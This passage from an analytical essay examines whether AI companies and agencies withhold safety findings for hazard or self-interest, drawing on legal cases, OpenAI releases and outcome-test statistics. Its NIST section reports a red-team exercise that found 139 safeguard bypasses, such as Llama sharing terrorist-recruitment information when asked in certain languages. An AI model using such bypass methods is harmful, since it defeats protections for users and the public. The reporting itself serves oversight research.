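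Outsiders can't see these numbers, but they can look for material that only one of the reasons would justify withholding. Alongside the report, OpenAI published a document on GPT-4's risks that described how an early version had responded to dangerous requests, with some of the worst details removed. OpenAI published a good deal of material that it could have withheld for fear of misuse, but withheld the model's size, which would be of little use to a criminal. This suggests that OpenAI chose what to leave out for competitive reasons.

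However, OpenAI was also worried about a race between developers, and this safety concern is a reason to withhold the same technical details as the commercial one. The best comparison is then with the release of GPT-4 itself. OpenAI went ahead with it, even though releasing a much better chatbot probably spurred competitors more than publishing the model's size would have. OpenAI could answer that the product had large benefits for users, whereas few users needed to know the model's size.

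The history is just as ambiguous. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, five years before GPT-4, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. It didn't say that competition would do the same. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, an earlier model, and described its training data. By 2023 its models were more capable and more valuable, which strengthened both the safety and the competitive reasons for withholding such details.

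In August 2025 OpenAI released two models for anyone to download and disclosed their sizes and architecture, although they outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests. Competitors had already published similar models, so the details were both less valuable and less dangerous. Because both reasons for secrecy had weakened, comparing the two releases can't show whether competition or safety mattered more. Checking whether OpenAI shared details confidentially might be more informative. OpenAI stated in its 2023 report that it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against openness. Doing so confidentially would pose little risk to either competitiveness or safety, so failing to do it would suggest a third reason for withholding the details.

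### Secrecy rules inside AI organizations

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, criticized its internal secrecy as broader than it needed to be. She objected to a policy that researchers shouldn't ask each other what they were working on, whose stated purpose was to stop dangerous ideas about AI from spreading. Taylor argued that the policy hid only who was working on a secret project, and that published papers would teach someone more about AI than knowing this would.

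MIRI could instead have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying which one. Taylor thought this would have protected the ideas just as well and isolated people less, so she inferred that the policy had some other motive, such as controlling people by keeping them apart. She added that no particular person needed to have this motive, because people can copy such habits from each other.

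One critic replied that intelligence agencies and military contractors have much stricter rules, and that their staff often can't admit that a project exists. This didn't persuade Taylor, who thought many established organizations work against their own stated aims. Another critic suggested that researchers might prefer a blanket rule because it saves them from deciding each time what they may say. Taylor answered that the policy was compulsory, but an organization may make a simple rule compulsory because complicated rules lead to mistakes. Taylor gives a good argument that the policy was broader than it needed to be, but a much weaker one that anyone wanted control. As in Reeves's case, a poor explanation doesn't reveal the true one, and MIRI may just have designed the policy badly.

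The AI company Conjecture adopted roughly the rule that Taylor preferred. Under its written policy, staff may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more. To explain why it restricts information even among people it trusts, the company calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

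The policy is also unusually easy to test because it covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, and excludes hazards to the company's public relations and reputation. Conjecture has to widen the policy explicitly before it hides anything else, so hiding an embarrassing result that had no bearing on AI progress would break its own rule. For each secret project, the staff involved write down what they may share more widely, rather than keeping everything secret. If someone asks directly, they should admit that they are following a policy of withholding information and explain why.

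In other respects the policy makes secrecy easier than openness. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the company will normally agree. Publishing a private project requires the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it released the policy. These outsiders could stop a dangerous publication, but they wouldn't notice if the company kept a harmless project secret for commercial reasons. Conjecture also asks staff to avoid discussing secret projects in writing where possible, which reduces the risk of leaks but leaves less for anyone to check later.

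### Inconsistency without bad faith

A company can also break its own rules through disorder. Different managers may handle similar reports, and one of them may be stricter or not have read the policy. Disorder should produce mistakes in both directions. If a company has departed from its stated rule 12 times and the departures were as likely to hurt it as to help it, the chance that ten or more would help it is

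(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 2%.

The numbers in the bracket are how many of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns have exactly 10, 11 or 12 departures that help the company. If only seven of the 12 helped it, disorder would be a good explanation, since seven or more would help it by chance 39% of the time. The calculation assumes that the company had equally many chances to err in each direction, which outsiders would have to check.

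People may also give a poor reason because they believe it. In the 1970s the US government said the Space Shuttle would make spaceflight cheaper. Soviet analysts worked out that it wouldn't, concluded that it must have a secret military purpose, and urged their government to build something similar. The US Air Force did plan to use the Shuttle, but the economic case seems to have been wrong mainly because the Shuttle's supporters were far too optimistic about how often it would fly.

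Finally, a company may be unable to defend an honest reason without revealing what it is withholding. If it has published one attack and withheld another that looks similar, it might have to justify the difference by explaining that the second works on every model trained in a certain way, which would tell attackers where to look. Outsiders who treat its silence as proof of bad faith would punish it for being careful. But if they always accept this excuse, any company can use it to avoid failing the test.

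Independent experts could settle this kind of dispute too, but they would have to see both the published attack and the withheld one, because the question is whether the company was right to treat them differently. If a company rejects every expert its critics propose and suggests nobody else, the risk of a leak is a much less convincing excuse.

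## Third test: did the withheld material prove hazardous or only embarrassing?

Once withheld material becomes public, outsiders can read it and check whether it contains the danger that its holder cited.

### Sorting what comes out

Coders can put each released item in one of four groups:

| | Embarrassing to the holder | Not embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Either motive could explain the secrecy, so check whether the holder could have removed the dangerous part | The stated reason holds up |
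| Not hazardous | The stated reason was a mistake, a rationalization or a pretext | The holder was too cautious, followed a blanket rule or had some other motive |

Where possible, reviewers should classify individual passages as hazardous or embarrassing, rather than whole documents. A report can contain one dangerous page and fifty that are only embarrassing, and the danger of that one page doesn't explain why the company withheld the rest.

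A finding's hazard, like its effect on the company, should be judged by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, when it decided to withhold the finding. Suppose a company withholds an attack in March because it seems to work on every major model, and in June researchers show that it is nearly harmless because it works only on one obsolete model. The company had a good reason to withhold the attack in March. That reason would be much weaker if the company could have run the same check in an afternoon. To keep withholding the attack after June, it would need a different reason.

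This test is hard to apply because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. One remedy is to show coders only the information the holder had at the time, and to mix in some items that did cause harm after publication. If the coders rate the harmful items no more dangerous than the rest, the hazard was hard to foresee, and a holder who misjudged it may well have been sincere.

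### The crash report in United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. One of its engines caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued the US government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first relied on its general power to keep its papers private. One of its regulations barred anyone from giving accident reports to outsiders without the approval of the Secretary of the Air Force. The trial judge rejected this argument. The Secretary then filed a formal claim that the plane had been on "a highly secret mission", and the Air Force's top lawyer swore that handing over the report would seriously hamper national security. But the Air Force offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew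 members about anything that wasn't classified. When the judge asked to see the report to check the claim, the government refused, and he ruled for the widows.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without examining the report. The majority said that judges can't leave control of the evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that a document would expose military secrets, a judge shouldn't insist on seeing it, even alone. The plane had been testing secret equipment, so the report would probably mention it. The widows could also get evidence from the surviving crew. The Court added that nothing suggested the equipment had caused the crash, so the widows should have been able to prove the cause without touching on secrets. By the same reasoning, the Air Force could perhaps have handed over the passages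 about the cause and cut the rest.

The widows settled for 75% of what the trial court had awarded them. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the government had declassified Air Force accident records, and she ordered those on the Waycross crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, the records mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident. The base commander, the mechanics and the crew had all made mistakes, and the committee notes that the secret project had nothing to do with the crash.

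One surviving widow and the heirs of the others went back to court for the remaining 25%, arguing that the Air Force had lied about the report, but they lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) explained for the appeals court that reopening a case after 50 years requires proof that an officer of the court intentionally committed fraud against the court itself and deceived it. The plaintiffs also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as truthful.

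The Secretary had written in his claim that the plane carried confidential equipment and that any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The heirs said that "its" referred to the equipment. The court thought it more natural to speak of an airplane's mission than a device's, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read "its" as referring to the plane in the 1950s. If the claim covered the workings of the B-29, the report did contain such information.

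The court found no fraud, but it didn't find that publishing the report would have done any harm. In a footnote, Aldisert listed some facts the report revealed about the secret mission, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. He wrote that nobody could say with certainty which seemingly trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy half a century earlier.

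That is a fair warning, but if outsiders accepted it in every case, no secret could fail the test. They can at least ask what the spy would have learned. The workings of the B-29 were not much of a secret by 1948, since the Soviet Union had kept several that landed on its territory during the war and flew its own copies at an air show in 1947. The squadron's name might have been more useful to a spy. A coder would probably classify the report as both hazardous and embarrassing, with the hazard confined to a few lines the Air Force could have removed.

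The Air Force's motive is still uncertain. Its regulation covered accident reports even when nobody had been negligent, so officials may have been defending a habit of secrecy rather than hiding this blunder. If so, protecting the secret equipment was still not their main reason for withholding the report.

The case also shows why it's hard to prove that a vague reason is a lie. If an AI company says that a report "could create security risks", at least one sentence in the report will nearly always make that true. Outsiders learn more by asking how much of the report could create such risks.

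### Griswold and the appeals panel

In 1971 US Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Erwin Griswold*, he argued that further publication would cause a "grave and immediate danger" to the country's security. The Court ruled against him 6–3. In 1989 he wrote in The Washington Post that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. The Nation's *Official Secrets Law* also quotes his broader conclusion that officials who classify documents are mainly concerned about embarrassment.

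Griswold's change of mind carries weight because people seldom admit they were wrong about the most famous case of their career. But he had 18 years of hindsight, and a fair judgment of the government depends on whether the danger looked real in 1971.

His secret brief to the Court named 11 items that he said would do serious damage. In *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, checks each item against the documents. One was a 1961 military plan for blocking part of Laos, but by 1971 US law forbade sending American troops there. Another was a footnote about weapons the Soviet Union could supply to North Vietnam. In the government's own published edition of the papers, censors deleted the footnote in one place but left the identical text in another. Officials could have known in 1971 that the plan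 was obsolete and that the footnote merely listed types of weapons, so this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

The brief also warned about four volumes on peace negotiations. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, never gave those volumes to the newspapers because he feared that publishing them would give the Nixon administration an excuse to break off talks. His caution may be partly why the leak was harmless. The government released most of the text of the four volumes in 1978, and the National Security Archive found none of the insults to allies that the brief had predicted. By then the war was over, so the release couldn't show how earlier publication would have affected the negotiations.

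Single cases like these may be unusual, but the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) provides a larger sample. It hears appeals from people who asked a US agency to declassify a document and were refused, and it decides by majority vote. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents between 1996 and fiscal year 2015. It released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about three quarters, and declassified 694 completely. The panel upheld agencies more often in fiscal 2019. ISCAP's *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) shows that, of the 88 documents it decided on that year, it released at least some withheld material from 53% (22 in full and 25 in part) and upheld the agencies on the other 41.

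This doesn't mean that half of all US secrets are improper. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, and experienced researchers presumably choose cases they expect to win. Most cases also take many years, so some documents may have been dangerous when an agency classified them and harmless by the time the panel voted.

An overturned decision also does not show that officials were avoiding embarrassment, as Griswold believed they were. Goitein (2023), a critic of excessive secrecy, told a US Senate committee that officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect sensitive information, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Under those conditions, even an official with nothing to hide would classify a doubtful document. Staff at AI companies may reason similarly. An employee could lose their job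 for publishing a dangerous attack, but few people get into trouble for withholding a harmless result.

### Outcome tests

If a company has withheld many findings as hazardous, outsiders can compare how often the alarming ones and the reassuring ones proved hazardous. This is an outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957 for detecting discrimination by lenders. Becker argued that if banks hold every applicant to the same standard, minority borrowers should repay their loans as often as white borrowers. If they repay more often, the banks are probably lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants.

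Here, the hit rate is the share of a company's withheld findings that prove hazardous. If 40% of the withheld reassuring findings prove hazardous but only 10% of the alarming ones do, the company seems to have withheld alarming findings on much weaker grounds. Outsiders can make this comparison without a list of everything the company published, because they only need to know how the withheld findings turned out.

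The main flaw of the outcome test, which statisticians call infra-marginality, is that the hit rate is an average, whereas bias shows up in borderline cases. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police who search any driver at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. The police search only the likelier drivers in each group, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test therefore indicates bias against Black drivers, even though the police applied the same rule to everyone.

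The flaw can also hide real bias. Suppose a company withholds 60 reassuring findings, each with a 25% chance of causing harm if published. It also withholds 60 alarming findings, some of them much less dangerous:

| Withheld findings | Chance of harm | Number | Prove hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Alarming | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Alarming | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Alarming | 75% | 20 | 15 |

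The hit rate is 15/60, or 25%, for reassuring findings. For alarming findings it is

(0.05 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.35,

or 35%. Going by the hit rates, an outsider would conclude that the company demanded stronger grounds before it withheld bad news. In fact it withheld alarming findings with a 5% chance of harm, while it required a 25% chance before it withheld reassuring ones. The 20 very dangerous findings, which any company would have withheld, raise the average and conceal the 20 that it had little reason to withhold.

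An outsider who knew the company's own risk estimates could compare the least dangerous alarming findings it withheld with the least dangerous reassuring ones. Of these borderline findings, only 1 in 20 of the alarming ones proved hazardous, compared with 1 in 4 of the reassuring ones. Without those estimates, it helps to compare withholding rates too, as Gaebler and Goel (2024) recommend in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Their test detects bias only if the company withholds alarming findings more often than reassuring ones and the alarming findings it withholds prove hazardous less often.

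If the company in the table had no findings with a 75% chance of harm, the hit rate for alarming findings would drop to 15%. If it also withheld a larger share of its alarming findings, both signs would then indicate bias. With the very dangerous findings included, the signs conflict and the test is inconclusive, which is disappointing but better than clearing the company.

Gaebler and Goel proved that their test is right under one main condition. As findings become more hazardous, the proportion that are alarming must either keep rising or keep falling. This could easily be false for AI. Alarming findings include both harmless admissions of carelessness and working attacks, while reassuring reports that explain how a safeguard works may fall somewhere in the middle. When one group varies more in hazard than the other, the test can fail badly. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two imaginary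 police forces with identical search rates and hit rates, one biased against the first group of drivers and the other against the second.

These problems also occur in real records. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white ones, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. On the outcome test alone, the police were biased against white drivers. Using a more elaborate statistical model, Simoiu and colleagues estimated that officers searched Black drivers once they saw a 6% chance of contraband, but white drivers only at 9%, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Gaebler and Goel applied their combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies and found signs of discrimination against Black people at 33 of them.

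Nobody has millions of withheld AI findings to analyse. Police also know at once whether a search has found anything, whereas a criminal who learns something from a published report is unlikely to admit it. Outcome tests are therefore more useful for AI as a warning against reading too much into averages. If a company reveals a few withheld reports that were dangerous, outsiders still know nothing about the weakest cases in which it made the same excuse.

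### GPT-2 and the danger that didn't appear

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. It published a paper and samples but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Companies give the same reason for withholding safety findings, although GPT-2 was a model rather than a finding. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

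The outcome is only weak evidence for many researchers' accusation that OpenAI exaggerated the danger to get attention. If OpenAI sincerely put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, it should have expected a 90% chance that nothing bad would happen, compared with 100% if it had invented the danger. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which hardly changes the odds. OpenAI had also said in February that it wasn't sure its decision was right and regarded it as an experiment.

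The delay might have prevented some misuse. It gave researchers nine months to study how well people and software could recognize GPT-2's writing. However, in August 2019 two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model. No obvious wave of misuse followed, which suggests that GPT-2 was fairly harmless by itself and that OpenAI's caution was not what kept people safe.

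OpenAI's 2019 warning was right about the kind of harm but too early. Much better models later made spam and propaganda cheap to write, and in May 2024 the company reported that covert influence campaigns had been using its models. But in 2019 OpenAI had to decide about one particular model, which was too weak to do much damage, so it isn't quite fair to call the warning foresight, as someone might today, or a false alarm, as someone would have in 2020.

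GPT-2 is best classed as neither very hazardous nor embarrassing. Nothing about the full model would have made OpenAI look bad, so the company wasn't covering up a failure. If it had a selfish motive, it was publicity, which this test isn't designed to detect. Outsiders who ask only whether secrecy hid something embarrassing will miss a company that gains from announcing that it is withholding something.

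### The breach that OpenAI kept quiet

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April and also told the board, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing people familiar with it.

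Those people said the executives had kept quiet because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the breach a threat to national security.

The news that a breach had occurred was embarrassing but not hazardous by itself. A description of how the hacker got in could have helped other hackers until OpenAI closed the gap, but the company could have announced the breach without including it. There is no sign that the newspaper's report led to another attack.

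The executives reportedly never cited the danger of disclosure, so it wasn't a pretext here. They thought the breach wasn't important enough to announce, and many companies would have done the same when no customer data was involved. The better question is whether they were right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board after the breach that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. (OpenAI later fired him. He said this was partly because of his security warnings, which the company denied.) If he was right about the company's defences, the public had good reason to want to know about the breach, even though this hacker had taken relatively little.

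### An unpublished government study

Governments withhold AI safety findings too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) never published the report on an October 2024 exercise in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organized the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool that generates video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation.

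The unpublished findings include both hazardous and unwelcome material. Some of the attacks got systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks, and exact instructions for repeating them would be hazardous. The exercise also tested NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to be useful. That result is awkward for NIST, but nobody could misuse it.

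People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the administration's hostility to work on diversity was part of the reason. The Decoder also mentions the theory that the government had become more interested in preventing AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well, which makes a purely partisan explanation less likely. NIST and its parent agency, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, so there is no official explanation to test.

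If NIST did cite misuse, it would have to explain why it couldn't publish a summary with the number of attacks, the types of safeguard that failed and the problems with its framework, but without the wording of any prompt. The news coverage has already gone further by revealing that Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups if users asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

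Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so they had a chance to fix what the researchers found. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change it for everyone. Meta can't do this for Llama, because people have downloaded copies that keep working as before. Without the report, a coder could only guess that most of the attacks on the other systems have stopped being hazardous since 2024, while some of those on Llama still work on the old copies.

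### What never comes out

Some of the most dangerous secrets may never become public, and those that do may be harmless by then. Imagine that a company withholds 100 findings, of which 60 are hazardous and 40 merely embarrassing. Three years later, 40 of the 60 are no longer hazardous because nobody uses the affected models any more. The company publishes 80 findings and withholds the 20 that are still hazardous.

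An outsider who asks whether the 80 published findings are dangerous now will find that none are, and will conclude that the company withheld everything for selfish reasons. An outsider who asks whether they were dangerous three years ago will find that 40 were, or 50%. That is much closer to the true figure of 60%, but still too low because it leaves out the 20 findings that remain secret.

The company can also bias the sample in its own favour. If it publishes only 10 of the 40 embarrassing findings along with the 40 expired hazards, 80% of what outsiders see will have been hazardous, and the company will look more honest than it was. Leaks are selective too, as Ellsberg's was, but they can happen before a hazard expires.

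Successful secrecy also leaves little evidence that it was necessary. If a company withholds an attack for two months, fixes the flaw and then publishes the details, nobody gets hurt, but the same would be true if the attack had never worked. With military secrets, there is often no way to tell these cases apart afterwards, but an AI company can keep an old version of its model and let independent testers try the attack on it. If the attack works, the company was withholding a real hazard. If it fails repeatedly under the original conditions, the company should explain why it thought the attack was dangerous.

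## Combining the results and judging motive

An honest company can fail any one of the three tests through bad luck or a coder's mistake. It's less likely to fail all three, so outsiders should combine the results.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% probability that a company's secrecy is self-serving, meaning that the company's own interest helped decide what it withheld. The company then does badly on every test. It withholds harmless findings more often when they are alarming, it has published a report that its stated reason should have covered, and some of the material it withheld turns out to be merely embarrassing. The outsider judges these results to be 3, 2 and 1.5 times as probable for a self-serving company as for an honest one. The odds become

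(0.3 / 0.7) × 3 × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 3.9,

which is a probability of about 79%.

An outsider has to count passes as well as failures, because counting only failures will eventually lead to finding every company guilty. If 60% of self-serving companies and 20% of honest ones would fail the first test, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a pass has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. An inconclusive result has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds.

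### When two tests share a mistake

Multiplying the ratios is right only if the tests are independent both among honest companies and among self-serving ones. Within each group, companies that fail one test must be no more likely than the others to fail the next.

This often won't be true. Suppose the coders know little biology and rate a dangerous report as safe to publish. An honest company that withheld the report will seem to have hidden an alarming finding without good reason, which counts against it in the first test. It will also seem to have treated two similar reports differently, which counts against it in the second. If the report later comes out, the same coders may call it embarrassing rather than dangerous.

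Imagine 100 self-serving companies and 100 honest ones:

| Result | Self-serving companies | Honest companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the first test | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Fail the second test | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Fail both | 39 | 10 | 3.9 |

If the tests were independent, 30 self-serving companies and 5 honest ones would fail both, for a ratio of 6. Here twice as many honest companies fail both, because the same coding errors hurt them twice. For an outsider who has already counted the first test, the second is worth only 3.9/3, or 1.3. The odds are then

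(0.3 / 0.7) × 3 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 2.5,

and the probability is about 71%.

Outsiders can make the tests more independent by using different findings and different coders for each. They should be especially careful when all the evidence comes from one episode. Facebook's decision to shelve its report on popular posts looks bad on the first two tests, and also on the third because the report contained nothing dangerous. But multiplying three full ratios would count that single decision three times.

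### Where the numbers come from

The best way to estimate how often honest and self-serving companies fail each test would be to count the failures in a large group of companies whose motives outsiders had established. Nobody has such a record for AI companies. Lawsuits have revealed the motives of some companies in other industries, but plaintiffs mostly sue companies they already suspect, so those cases would exaggerate how common self-serving secrecy is.

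Outsiders can use a Fisher test to calculate how easily luck could explain the company's record, but they can't calculate the chance that the coders misjudged a hazard or that the alarming findings were less reliable. When an honest company gets a bad result, these explanations are often more likely than luck. The ratios and the 30% are therefore mostly judgement.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate and the ratios chosen for the tests. With the reduced ratio for the second test, someone who started at 10% would end at 39%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 85%. Someone who started at 30% but thought all the tests were weak, with ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, would end at 46%. Publishing "71%" as if it were a measurement would therefore be misleading. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. Further test results should bring two people closer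 if they differ because one trusted the company more to begin with, but they need to ask a biologist if they differ over whether a published report was as dangerous as a withheld one.

### How a company can be self-serving without a liar

A 71% probability that secrecy is self-serving covers rationalization as well as deliberate concealment, so the probability that someone lied is lower. If only one in four self-serving companies conceals deliberately, the probability of deliberate concealment is about 18%.

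It also covers companies in which several people each filter the findings a little. Suppose a harmless finding needs the approval of a research manager, a security reviewer, a lawyer and a press officer. Each of them approves 95% of the reassuring findings they see and 85% of the alarming ones. The shares that get through all four are

0.95⁴ ≈ 81% and 0.85⁴ ≈ 52%,

so the company withholds 19% of its harmless reassuring findings and 48% of its harmless alarming ones. A 10-point difference in each person's decisions has become a 29-point difference in the company's.

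It would be hard to accuse any one reviewer of bias. A research manager who sees 20 findings of each kind will on average stop three alarming ones and one reassuring one, which is far too few to show bias. All four reviewers may also have respectable reasons, even if the company publicly cites only misuse. The real effect is probably larger than 29 percentage points, because researchers learn which findings get blocked and stop submitting them.

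### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Psychologists call reasoning that leans towards a desired conclusion motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed decades of experiments and argued that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memories selectively for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

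In one of Kunda's own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. In a later study, people who had reason to dislike a result rated the research methods as weaker but still recognized which parts were strong, so evidence limits this kind of bias without removing it.

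People may also reason better when they have a side to defend. In another experiment that Kunda reviewed, participants had to estimate whether a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness claimed. People usually ignore how common green cars are. But participants asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer used this information and correctly gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda cautions that they may just have thought harder. Either way, a company's lawyer who finds a real danger in publishing a report may have found it because the client wanted a reason not to publish.

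Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people also keep looking for longer when they dislike the answer, according to a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they were ill, others that it would turn green if they were healthy. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. In a second experiment, participants turned over cards with mostly damning information about a student's intelligence. Those who liked the student kept turning cards for longer than those who didn't.

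A difference in effort is enough to bias a company's decisions. Suppose that each hour a reviewer spends looking for dangers in a report has a 20% chance of turning up one serious enough to justify withholding it. The reviewer spends one hour on a welcome report and five on an unwelcome one. The chance of finding a danger is 20% for the first and

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

for the second, even if the two reports are equally hazardous. The dangers may all be real. The company is biased because nobody spent another four hours on the welcome report.

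Psychologists still disagree about how much of this comes from desire. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so when they reject unwelcome evidence, an experimenter can't easily tell whether desire or belief is responsible. A 2011 experiment tried to separate the two by studying future parents who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care. They favoured whichever research method made day care look good, which suggested that desire caused the bias. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reported that a much larger replication found the reverse. Participants judged the studies by what they already believed, regardless of what they hoped was true. Those who had to say which research method was better before they saw any results did not show this bias.

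That replication didn't repeat Ditto and Lopez's experiments, and it hasn't settled the matter. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that measured people's beliefs and wishes separately and found that both affected how they judged a study. In related research on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict), a replication of one major type of experiment failed. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) says this doesn't disprove the theory.

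So some AI companies' bad results on these tests have an innocent explanation. Researchers who sincerely believe their model is safe may demand more confirmation of an alarming result even if the company has nothing to lose by publishing it. If such confidence is common, honest companies fail the first test more often. If 40% of them fail it instead of 20%, the test's ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the combined probability falls from 71% to 56%.

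Outsiders can look for cases where the expected result differs from the one the company wants. For example, professional attackers usually expect to break a new model's safeguards, while the company would rather they didn't. If the company demands extra confirmation even for successful attacks that its own testers predicted, it can't be doing so because the results were surprising.

### Signs that separate the three

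Outsiders who could see more of a company's work might tell deliberate concealment, rationalization and filtering apart:

| Evidence | Deliberate concealment | Rationalization | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff give a different reason from the public one | Staff give the same reason | Each department gives its own reason |
| Precautions inside the company | Staff treat the material as harmless | Staff treat it as dangerous | Precautions vary by department |
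| Reviewers set criteria before they see results | Managers look for a way around them | The bias shrinks | The bias shrinks only where reviewers do this |

The precautions are probably the most useful sign, because they take effort. A company that believes a report contains a working attack will limit who can read it, hurry to fix the flaw and perhaps warn competitors whose models share it. If hundreds of employees can open the report and the flaw stays open for months, the company probably doesn't believe its own warning, though it may just be badly organized.

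Setting criteria in advance should help with sincere bias, as it did in the day care study. Kunda cites experiments in which people made fewer errors if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, but not if they learned this afterwards. A company that asks its reviewers to explain a redaction only after they have made it may therefore improve the explanation but not the decision.

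Some cases fall between lying and sincere bias. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) surveyed 122 people and then another 225, and found that they held some beliefs because those beliefs seemed morally good, while admitting that they lacked evidence for them. In further experiments, people noticed that moral concerns had biased their reasoning and approved of it. Similarly, an employee who thinks the world will be safer if a careful company wins the AI race might knowingly accept a weak argument for withholding bad news, and not consider this dishonest.

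### From motive to blame

Whether a company should have withheld something depends on what effects publication would have had, and outsiders can argue about that without knowing the company's motive. Suppose a company's model produces a workable recipe for a pathogen, and the company withholds the transcript only because it fears lawsuits. It is right to withhold the recipe, even though its motive is selfish. Another company might learn that its model often gives dangerous advice about children's medicines, and withhold this because it sincerely fears that parents would panic. Despite that decent motive, children may be poisoned because their parents didn't know.

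A biased company may still have an ordinary reason for withholding a particular finding. The biased company in the first test withheld 46 of its 100 findings, while an honest company with the same findings would have withheld 38. Bias therefore accounts for only about 8 of the 46, or 17%, and the company had an ordinary reason to withhold the rest. But bias accounts for about eight of the ten alarming but harmless findings it withheld, so critics who accuse the company over a specific finding would have the strongest case with one of those ten.

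How critics word the accusation also matters. MacCoun (1998) observed that people usually call someone's work biased with indignation, as if the person had broken a rule. A company told that its disclosures are biased will probably take this as an accusation of lying and defend itself against that. Blame should depend on which kind of self-serving secrecy critics can show. People who knowingly give a false reason deserve the most blame. People who rationalize may be careless, especially if someone has warned them. Where many people each filter a little, the managers who could have checked the combined effect are more responsible than a press officer who blocked three findings.

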